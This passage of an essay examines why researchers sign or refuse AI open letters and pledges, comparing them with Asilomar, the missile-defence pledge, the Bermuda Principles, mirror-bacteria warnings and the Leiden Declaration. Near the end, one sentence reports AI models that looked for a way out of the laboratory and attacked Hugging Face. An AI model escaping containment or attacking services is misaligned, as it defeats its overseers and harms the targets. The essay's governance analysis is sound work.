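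Someone replied that the letter asked for a pause of *at least* six months, so a person who thought the protocols were far off could read it as a call for an indefinite pause. The refuser conceded the point but, after thinking about it overnight, still didn't sign. They distrusted the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium, and they disagreed with its implication that the problem with technology leaders is that they are unelected. They would have signed a letter that only argued for the pause.

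Gebru and her colleagues had singled out that same sentence about unelected leaders as one they agreed with, so the drafters could not have pleased both sides by rewording it. If they had removed it, along with everything else the pause didn't need, they would probably have gained at least one signature.

### Agreeing with the text and not signing

The other obstacle is that some researchers decline to sign statements they agree with. Mateusz Bagiński and a fellow campaigner who writes as Ishual found this when they circulated a short statement in support of banning superintelligence. They sent it to people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the leading companies, and later published the reasons some supporters gave for not signing, along with their own replies. Seven of the objections matter most here.

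| Objection | The campaigners' reply | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A word is ambiguous | A short text can't hold everyone's nuances | Redrafting |
| The ban has no way to end | Politicians can lift any ban once scientists and the public want that | Redrafting |
| My main concern is missing | Adding it would put off people with other priorities | Redrafting, at some cost |
| I don't want to expose myself | Say who, or how many people, would have to sign with you | Company |
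| The safety community has limited political capital | Silence has costs too, and the arguments are strong | Company, in part |
| I would word it differently | Sign this and publish your own version as well | Nothing the drafters can do |
| Policy is outside my expertise | Policymakers need clear signals from experts | Nothing, if the text asks for a policy |

Both authors are advocates who report other people's reasons in order to answer them. They don't say how many people gave each reason, and someone who mostly disagreed might have given a campaigner a polite excuse instead of their real reason. The list shows what kinds of objection exist, but not how common they are.

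Redrafting a statement is difficult because, as Ishual and Bagiński point out, any change means asking every earlier signatory again. Drafters may also want the ambiguity. Nate Soares complained that a reader could take the phrase "address emerging risks" in "Pacing the Frontier" to mean recent break-ins when a signatory meant the end of humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi responds that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that a plainer word such as "stop" would have lost many signatures. Accepting ambiguity to get more signatures may be worthwhile in a request to a government, but it would be a bad trade in a promise, because signatories have to know what they are promising to do.

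A sentence on how the ban could end would be easy to add, but the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement was the part Ball disliked. He never said he would have signed without it, so it probably gained the organisers a public critic rather than losing them a signatory.

The campaigners are right that a longer text gives people more to reject, but whether to add a missing concern depends on what it is. A large majority of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed were seriously concerned about AI-generated misinformation, so adding a line about it would be unlikely to stop many of them from signing.

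Signing as a group would most clearly help researchers who fear exposure. Someone who won't sign alone may be happy to sign alongside a hundred colleagues, and the campaigners suggest that people could agree to sign once enough of their peers have. A group would also ease some worries about political capital, since critics find it harder to dismiss many people than one.

But Ishual and Bagiński are too quick to dismiss the harm a bad text can do. In thezvi's account, opponents have used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause. thezvi refused to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and now considers that reaction a mistake. Researchers therefore have a reasonable argument for being careful about what they sign, even if some use it too often.

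Only the researcher can decide whether to sign a statement they would have worded differently. Soares signed the superintelligence statement, although he would have written it differently, because he wanted to avoid splitting over small differences. Ishual and Bagiński accept that people have a good reason not to sign a statement that doesn't accurately capture their view.

The objection about expertise is more relevant to anyone who wants a commitment from researchers. A specialist in image recognition may feel unqualified to tell governments whether to ban a technology, but is well qualified to decide how to run their own experiments. A commitment about researchers' own laboratory practice would largely avoid this objection, although it would require more of the people who sign.

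### Signing without agreeing

Signatures can also overstate agreement. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Almost none of the signatories who replied had much hope that the pause would happen. They signed because they thought AI development was too fast and wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

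These people signed to join a public argument. The researcher who worried about the safety protocols and refused to sign treated a signature as a statement that every sentence in the letter was true. Both approaches are reasonable for an open letter, but organisers who count the names can't tell which one a signatory had in mind. The looser approach would be a serious problem in a pledge, because a person could promise to follow twelve rules while privately rejecting eleven of them.

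On the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* explained their reasons on its website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for pacing AI should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace. He hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google expected that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he thought that if governments or companies did try it, planning ahead would be better than improvising in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wanted to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

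Other signatories disagreed with each other more openly:

- Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", while Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he is wary of how governments might use the technology.
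- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, without reducing the pace of research and development.

Despite their reservations, the commenters could support the statement's actual request, to develop tools, with a few exceptions such as Achiam, who doubted automated research. Lauren Deason of Meta said that the phrase about pacing the frontier needed much more clarity, but she supported international cooperation to define it. The agreement was smaller than the number of signatures suggests, but more real than the pause letter's, because people like Vardi rejected that letter's text itself. The commenters are only about 6% of the statement's signatories,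 and people with reservations may have been more likely to comment.

Bennett and Moore can both ask the government to build tools for slowing AI development, but their disagreement would matter as soon as anyone proposed using them. If their employers asked them to agree on when to do so, they would probably give different answers.

### Employers and rivals

On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously. Many of them worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies publicly supported the statement and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. An employer's approval evidently doesn't remove every reason to stay anonymous. Some people may have worried about strangers online or a future employer, but the list doesn't include their reasons.

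An employer's support could also push people to sign. A junior engineer who sees the chief executive's name at the top of a list may feel that not signing would look odd. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and more than nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed on the first day. But the possibility is another reason to be careful about comparing support across companies.

Some people who used their names were quite critical. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, said she had signed in a personal capacity.

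Company staff also face suspicion from outside critics, who often say they want to exaggerate their products' power or obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. O'Callahan (2026), who works at Google, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. But he can vouch only for people he knows, and a company with other motives can still benefit from a sincere engineer's signature. Signing exposes even sincere staff to this accusation, though a text that restricted their own companies would be harder to dismiss as self-serving.

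Competition gives people a reason to ask a government to slow everyone down, but also a reason not to promise to slow down alone. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that competition keeps companies' work on catastrophic risks to a minimum, and many other commenters said something similar. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because companies don't trust each other to stop.

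Some signatories hoped a public list could reduce this mistrust. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once researchers at different companies in China and the United States saw that others also wanted to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor who signed the 2023 letter, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Another signatory, Alessandro Perilli, doubted that people with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in their way. More than three years after the letter, companies were still racing. But Klingner's hope hasn't really been tested, because "Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees of mostly American companies.

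### Asking before drafting

A reader of Ishual and Bagiński's list suspected that they had worked in the wrong order, by writing a statement and then asking researchers to sign it. The reader advised them to start by asking the people whose signatures they most wanted what a statement would need to include or leave out for them to sign. The organisers could then write a draft that already had some support and revise it until nobody had a major objection. The reader believed that scientific bodies write their position statements this way, and guessed that the Center for AI Safety had done so with its sentence on extinction.

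Someone who had privately circulated the 2025 superintelligence statement called this a great but difficult strategy, and thought the statement's organisers had secured some major signatories before sending it out more widely. Organisers can also try to persuade people who privately support an existing text to say so publicly, as Ishual and Bagiński were attempting to do. That seems a better use of time when fear is the obstacle, but it won't do much for people who object to the text.

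The disputes over earlier letters support the advice. The pause letter cited Gebru and her colleagues, who then publicly disowned it. Kokotajlo thought the condition in the superintelligence statement would appeal to Ball, but it put him off. A few phone calls beforehand might have revealed both problems, though not necessarily solved them.

However, asking first can weaken a letter, because people tend to ask for softer wording on anything that affects them. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI endorsed the letter and hundreds of its staff signed it, but its request didn't require OpenAI to do anything. The wording of the question also matters, because researchers asked "What would you sign?" can answer with a demand on someone else. There is no sign that the organisers of any of these letters asked, "What would you be willing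 to do yourself?"

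## How other sciences agreed on limits and rules for their own work

In July 1974, eleven American biologists announced in the journal *Science* that they would put off two kinds of genetic experiment, and they asked scientists everywhere to do the same. Seven months later, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

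Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that each new technology, including AI, prompts someone to ask whether this is another Asilomar moment. The historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that the Asilomar conference has become a "mythical sort of event". The actual conference was messier, and its details matter to anyone who wants AI researchers to repeat it.

### One experiment and a public letter

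Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and a microbiologist there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. Berg was annoyed, but he asked around and then postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

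*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that by 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to join DNA. When Boyer mentioned it at a conference, the participants who were still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the risks. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled one of them saying that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

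They did so in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring:

- Type 1: experiments that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria didn't already have.
- Type 2: experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings of DNA called plasmids.

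They wanted scientists to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but didn't ask anyone to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

This was a self-binding commitment and a moratorium. The letter is clear about who would stop doing what, but less clear about when the deferral would end. It would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the DNA from spreading. The letter includes no inspections or penalties. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Boyer and Cohen, whose method had caused the alarm, both signed and so agreed to give up some of its uses.

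The committee kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would go along with it, according to Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' surveys, wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to see what the case could teach people worried about AI.

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, read a version of the letter that seemed to ban his life's work because the printer had dropped a word, and he complained that the biologists were pompous. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama instead wanted tighter restrictions. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for them and promised to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing.

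Despite the grumbling, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to Grace and to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). There were no inspections, so this can only mean that nobody knew of a violation. But biologists had little reason to violate the moratorium secretly, because they could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed them. A company that trains a model, by contrast, can profit from it without telling anyone how it was trained.

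### Four days in February 1975

According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 155 people took part: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. All were invited. Session chairs chose some of them, and the rest were doing or planning recombinant DNA research or had special knowledge of its hazards.

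Small working groups had to bring draft rules to the conference. The plasmid group brought a long, strict classification of experiments. The animal virus group hadn't realised that its report was due and wrote two pages on the Sunday night before the conference opened. The second page was a minority report by Andrew Lewis of the NIH, who wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait until safer carriers for the DNA existed. A day later the group issued a new version, closer to his position, which all eight signatories supported. Organisers of a consensus text often leave out a lone objector, but including Lewis improved this one.

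James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's strict categories. He had signed the 1974 letter, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, worried that detailed recommendations would become law.

The best idea of the week was biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted in an afternoon session he led. It meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Until then, people had mostly discussed physical containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air. One group of specialists stayed up late and had a design for a safer virus by morning. People no longer had to choose between allowing an experiment and banning it, because they could ask how weak the bacteria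 had to be.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers frightened the scientists. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold them liable if their research hurt somebody, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson writes that they then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks".

The organising committee spent the night writing a statement. Berg hoped to get through it in the morning without formal votes, but Brenner forced one on whether to resume work with safeguards, and nearly everyone voted in favour. The participants then argued about details until lunch, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Someone counted about four votes against, including those of Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Two other participants later said they had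 also voted no, so the count may have been slightly low.

People voted by raising their hands in front of colleagues and journalists, so the vote isn't a very good measure of their private opinions. Grace repeats a later author's claim, based on what Boyer and Cohen told him, that the mood was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they wished. Boyer and Cohen both had reason to resent the outcome, but the complaint is plausible. The organisers also kept editing the statement after the vote, which annoyed some people who had voted for it.

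### Matching precautions to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledged that participants might assess the risks differently. They still agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they turned this principle into four levels of containment.

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
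|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that are well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that probably can't spread or cause disease more easily | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms with a real chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than outside, weakened bacteria |
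| High | Organisms that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

They then sorted types of experiment into these levels. For example, most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals needed low-risk containment, while work with DNA from mammals needed moderate-risk containment and weakened bacteria. Experiments had to wait if they used DNA from highly dangerous organisms, used toxin genes, or grew more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

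A biologist planning an experiment could look up which level applied to it, and most AI statements offer nothing that specific. Assigning experiments to levels was partly guesswork, and the writers called the assignments interim. They said the standards should be stricter at the beginning and change as people learned more. That made the agreement easier to accept for sceptics, who expected the evidence to prove them right. The worried participants gave up little, since they would get the precautions first.

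The published statement does not cover monitoring, which is an important gap. The draft included a section on it, but the participants never got round to discussing it. The organisers cut the section on the grounds that it mainly concerned American institutions, and outlined a monitoring system in their report to the academy instead. In public, the biologists could only urge each other to use the levels as a guide until national bodies wrote proper codes.

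### Rules attached to grants

An NIH committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they assigned each type of experiment a physical level, from P1 to P4, and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. EK2, for example, required bacteria so weak that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the bacteria to animals to verify that they were safe.

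Until then, the promise had depended on researchers wanting their colleagues' good opinion. Now the NIH, which funded the vast majority of this research in the United States, could withhold funding from researchers who broke it.

After 1972, the NIH shared some potentially hazardous viruses only with scientists who signed a memorandum of understanding, which was Lewis's idea. These virologists were making a written promise about their own laboratories, but Fredrickson mentions in a footnote that a number of them didn't keep it. The moratorium came a couple of years later, and everyone is said to have kept it. Part of the difference is probably that the whole field was watching the moratorium, while the memorandum was a private matter between two laboratories.

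Companies didn't depend on the NIH, and many people expected them to ignore the guidelines. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. None became law. Scientists were less successful at keeping control locally. Grace reports that the Cambridge council temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists.

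The feared organisms never appeared, and regulators began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The case shows that scientists in one field could agree to stop, do so, and then follow rules. But because no dangerous organism appeared, it doesn't show whether the rules would have held one back, or whether biologists would have given up the technology if the evidence had turned out badly. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that the danger was so small.

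### What made the agreement possible

The biologists had several advantages at once, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Control over funding is the most obvious, but it can't explain the moratorium, which scientists observed before any funder required it.

I think people usually underestimate how much it helped the moratorium that waiting was easy. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a few types of experiment, and everyone knew that a conference was coming. Biologists could work on something else in the meantime without falling behind, because their rivals were waiting too. Brenner's weakened bacteria then gave them a way to resume the paused experiments.

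They also feared what would happen if they failed. Many wanted to regulate themselves before Congress did, and Dworkin's talk on liability made them more eager to do so.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, although critics thought these were the most serious questions. Paul Berg defended the exclusions by saying that such uses were still far in the future, and he and David Baltimore thought the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They may well be right, but the exclusions meant that the agreement covered the part of the problem on which it was easiest to agree.

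Critics have also objected to who made the decision. During the conference, Science for the People handed out an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this wisely by themselves, and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025) makes a broader complaint in *Taking responsibility*, an extract of which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted. He argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and that this idea may have won public acquiescence at first but has since "engendered reactive distrust". Berg thinks nearly the opposite, that the scientists gained the public's trust because they raised the alarm themselves, in front of reporters, and accepted setbacks to their own work. Both views could be true of different people or different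 decades.

One weakness among the participants supports the critics. Berg noticed that scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

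### Physicists refuse the money

In 1985, ten years after Asilomar, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. No funder would enforce this pledge, because it was a promise to refuse funding. By 1986 the organisers had about 6,500 signatures from academic scientists and engineers, including more than half of the professors at the leading American physics departments.

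That is unusually strong support for a commitment that binds its own signers. The commitment was easy to understand and fairly easy to check, since universities generally know who pays for their research. A promise like this can attract a great many signatures if people feel strongly enough.

The pledge's effect is much harder to establish. The programme continued, and its managers said they had more applications from universities than they could fund. Most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories anyway. The organisers could reply that they had wanted to deny the programme the prestige of the best physicists, and that the pledge made members of Congress more sceptical. But the signatories could withhold only their own labour, and plenty of other people were willing to do the work. AI researchers who refuse to work on a particular system would face the same difficulty.

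### Geneticists set a daily deadline

In the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, a laboratory that kept its data to itself for a few months could get ahead of the others or apply for patents. In February 1996 the leaders of the main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post online new DNA sequences longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours.

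The commitment was easy to check because anyone could open the public database and see whether a laboratory's data had arrived. The large funders, including the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, had people at the meeting and made data release a condition of funding. Each laboratory that shared its data also knew that its competitors were doing the same, so it didn't lose much by sharing.

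The agreement held only where the funders had power. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company created to read the genome with private money. Celera didn't follow the Bermuda Principles and set its own terms for access to its data.

### Virologists sign opposite statements

In 2014 a similar effort divided the field of virology. Some virologists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might start, and critics fear that such a virus could escape and start one. In January 2012, flu researchers had agreed to pause some of this work, and the pause ended up lasting about a year. In July 2014, after a series of accidents at US government laboratories, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group went further. They wanted to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had made an objective, quantitative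 assessment of the risks and benefits.

Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, published a statement. Its signatories were confident that researchers could do this work safely and considered it essential for understanding disease. They also warned that the benefits of research are too unpredictable to weigh accurately against the risks. The two groups therefore disagreed about both the danger and whether the proposed method could settle the question.

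In October 2014, the US government paused its funding for certain experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after introducing a new review process.

As in 1974, the field was small and public money paid for most of the work. But this time critics proposed the limits, rather than the people who did the experiments, and many of those critics worked in other fields and would have lost nothing from them. Nobody had an equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria that would have satisfied both sides, since the altered virus was often the whole point of the experiment.

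### A promise about buying DNA

In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of values and commitments, and others signed later. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was among the leading figures. Most of the text is general, but the signatories made one very concrete commitment, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

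DNA orders were a good place for the signatories to require screening. A protein that exists only on a computer can't infect or poison anyone, and to make it, a laboratory usually has to order the DNA that encodes it. Screening those orders can therefore catch a dangerous design whatever software produced it. Several large suppliers already screened their orders, so many signatories could keep the promise without changing anything. An auditor could check compliance against a laboratory's purchase records, although the signatories didn't set up any audit.

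Someone who wants to make a toxin won't sign the pledge, and can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. But if enough customers insist on screening, suppliers have a commercial reason to provide it, so a modest pledge by scientists could affect people who never signed it.

### Stopping before anyone can start

The call not to create mirror bacteria is the closest of these cases to a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria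 without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning.

Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. That gave the warning much of the credibility that Berg's group had in 1974.

The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* describes the fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, where Campos and the biologist Drew Endy gathered 300 people from six continents. Discussions of worrying future research repeatedly reminded Campos of the original debates. Scientists continued discussing mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year.

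The timing helped a great deal. The scientists estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company was selling them and few careers depended on them. Scientists could also rule out making living mirror cells without giving up useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs, because those molecules can be made without a living mirror cell. People who want to prohibit superintelligence are attempting something similar, but they started when several of the world's richest companies were already trying to build it.

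### Sixteen authors and a declaration on mathematics

The most recent case, a declaration on AI in mathematical research, concerns AI directly, though its signatories are mainly users of AI and people affected by it. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from ten countries attended a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. Sixteen of them then spent eight months writing the declaration, with comments from many colleagues.

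Michael Harris, one of the sixteen, wrote in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner (2026) that their relations to AI were "extremely varied" and that they discussed several options for the scope of the text at length. In Leiden they decided to publish only when everyone agreed, so any one of them could hold up publication. "The process tested everyone's patience", Rodrigo Ochigame, another of the sixteen, told Gizmodo in *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The Asilomar committee, by contrast, wrote its statement overnight and outvoted the dissenters.

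The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June with just over 130 signatures and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body. By 24 November the eleven-page declaration had 4,445 signatures, nine times as many as the October containment letter.

The authors began with what they wanted to protect: proofs that people can verify and understand, credit for those who did the work, and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own problems. Then they described how AI threatens each one. For instance, a model can produce a proof that looks right but contains an error very hard to find, or a company can announce a result in a press release without a paper that others can check.

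Most of the declaration consists of recommendations, and the first eleven are for individual mathematicians. Some are much easier to check than others. One is that mathematicians include a section in every paper disclosing which AI tools and other software they used. Any reader can see whether that section is there, though not whether it is complete. Ochigame thought the disclosure section might be the easiest item to put into effect. The recommendation that mathematicians evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work" is much harder to check, because each person could interpret it differently.

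The remaining recommendations are that mathematical organisations and funders should write policies and insist on peer review, that governments should regulate the AI industry, and that companies working with mathematicians should meet the same standards as academics. All sixteen authors gave university affiliations, so none of them could agree to the last recommendation on a company's behalf.

Strictly speaking, the text is advice rather than a self-binding commitment. It uses the verbs "recommend" and "encourage", so a signatory who hides the use of a chatbot hasn't broken a promise. Still, the signatories would have to follow the advice themselves, which makes it more demanding than nearly all of the AI statements. The soft wording presumably helped attract signatures. Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, said he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. An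 institute at Carnegie Mellon University that endorsed the text called its recommendations "intentionally modest".

The declaration appealed to people who would have little reason to sign the same opinion of AI. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, praised it and said that he thinks about mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. Kevin Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, who both work on getting computers to check proofs, praised it too. They could agree because the declaration started from professional standards that mathematicians shared long before anyone argued about AI. AI researchers also share some standards, such as reporting experiments honestly and not breaking into other people's computers.

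It is too soon to know whether mathematicians will follow the declaration. It probably has the best chance if journals enforce it, which they could do by refusing papers without a disclosure section.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The table can only be a rough comparison because the cases differ on several conditions at once. The last row describes the situation in AI.

| Case | Who had to agree | Commercial stakes | Who controlled the money | Did they agree on the harm? |
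|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small field | Low at first | Mostly the NIH | Only that it was possible |
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | Thousands of academics | High for contractors, low for signatories | The programme they refused | Signatories did; the government didn't |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | A few large laboratories | Moderate and rising | Public and charitable funders | Mostly |
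| Pathogen experiments, 2014 | A small field | Low | Mostly governments | No |
| Protein design, 2024 | Hundreds of scientists | High and rising | Public funders and companies | Partly |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Very few scientists | Almost none yet | Mostly public and charitable funders | Largely |
| Leiden Declaration, 2026 | A large academic field | Low for mathematicians, high for AI companies | Universities and public funders | Partly |
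| AI, 2026 | A few companies for the largest models, tens of thousands of people for research practice | Very high | Companies, for the largest models | No |

In 1975, participants who thought recombinant DNA was harmless accepted the same four levels as participants who feared an epidemic. In the surveys, AI researchers also agree more about precautions than about danger. The biologists had no better evidence than AI researchers do. Grace judged the two risks about equally speculative, and in both cases the people assessing them had to reason well outside their own expertise.

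In her 2015 comparison, she found that respected biologists led the action on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led it on AI. This part is now out of date, because Hinton and Bengio have since taken the lead, though mostly by asking others to act. Quartz compares Berg's committee to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. That makes the AI field look slightly better than it should, because Berg and his colleagues stayed in their jobs and gave up experiments they wanted to do.

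The idea that transfers best to AI is matching containment to risk. A version of the October letter with several levels, each with its own test of hacking ability and its own precautions, would be closer to what biologists agreed in 1975 than a single default of disconnection. It would also avoid treating every programming assistant as a dangerous model. Setting the levels would be harder for AI because models can look for a way out of the laboratory, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did, and bacteria don't. The levels might therefore need revising with each new model.

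The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that agreement was easier at Asilomar because few people were involved. AI research is a far larger field, but a limit on the largest training runs would need the agreement of fewer organisations than the 1974 moratorium did, so field size is a weaker objection than it seems. The obstacle to such a limit is competition between those organisations.

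Berg doubted that Asilomar could be repeated for controversies like the one over embryonic stem cells. He thought such a conference fails when economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict dominates, and pointed out that Asilomar had ended before a permanent opposition could form. He wasn't writing about AI, but by his criteria a similar conference on AI has poor prospects, because companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and the camps have been arguing for years. Biotechnology companies give some reason for optimism, since they obeyed guidelines that didn't bind them. However, they could follow those guidelines by working safely, without having to stay behind a competitor.

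The biggest difference is that no public funder like the NIH pays for the most capable AI models, so none can make the companies developing them follow a rule by threatening to withdraw a grant. Public agencies do fund much of the academic research on AI, and researchers need conferences and journals to accept their papers. Rules for how universities test dangerous models could therefore have the kind of backing that the 1976 guidelines had, even if the companies never agreed to them.

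## Whether codes and pledges change what people do

Biologists obeyed the containment rules of 1976 partly because the NIH could take away their grants. An AI researcher who breaks a safety commitment will usually risk much less, so it matters how much promises change behavior when no funder enforces them. In experiments, showing people a code of ethics has had no visible effect, but asking them to swear an oath has made some of them more honest. Outside experiments, researchers and companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice and that other people could check.

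### Showing developers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, updated its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid causing harm, respect privacy and be honest about what their systems can do. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't need to be members to write software, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising.

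*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read eleven short scenarios on topics such as collecting users' data, code quality and honesty towards customers. The researchers told one group to consider the ACM code while deciding, and compared its answers with a control group's. They found no significant difference on any scenario, among students or professionals.

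Thilo Hagendorff concluded in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) that such guidelines have almost no effect on how people in technology behave. The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. If half of the professionals saw the code, each group had about 52 people, and a comparison of that size will miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations more often than not. An effect of 0.4 would already be large for a page of text. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and people can easily choose the decent option in a questionnaire even if they would act differently under a deadline, so a code has little room to improve their answers.

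The participants also hadn't promised anything. They had only read someone else's rules once. The result is a good reason not to expect much from publishing a code and hoping researchers will absorb it, but it is little evidence about how people behave when they choose to commit themselves.

### Swearing an oath

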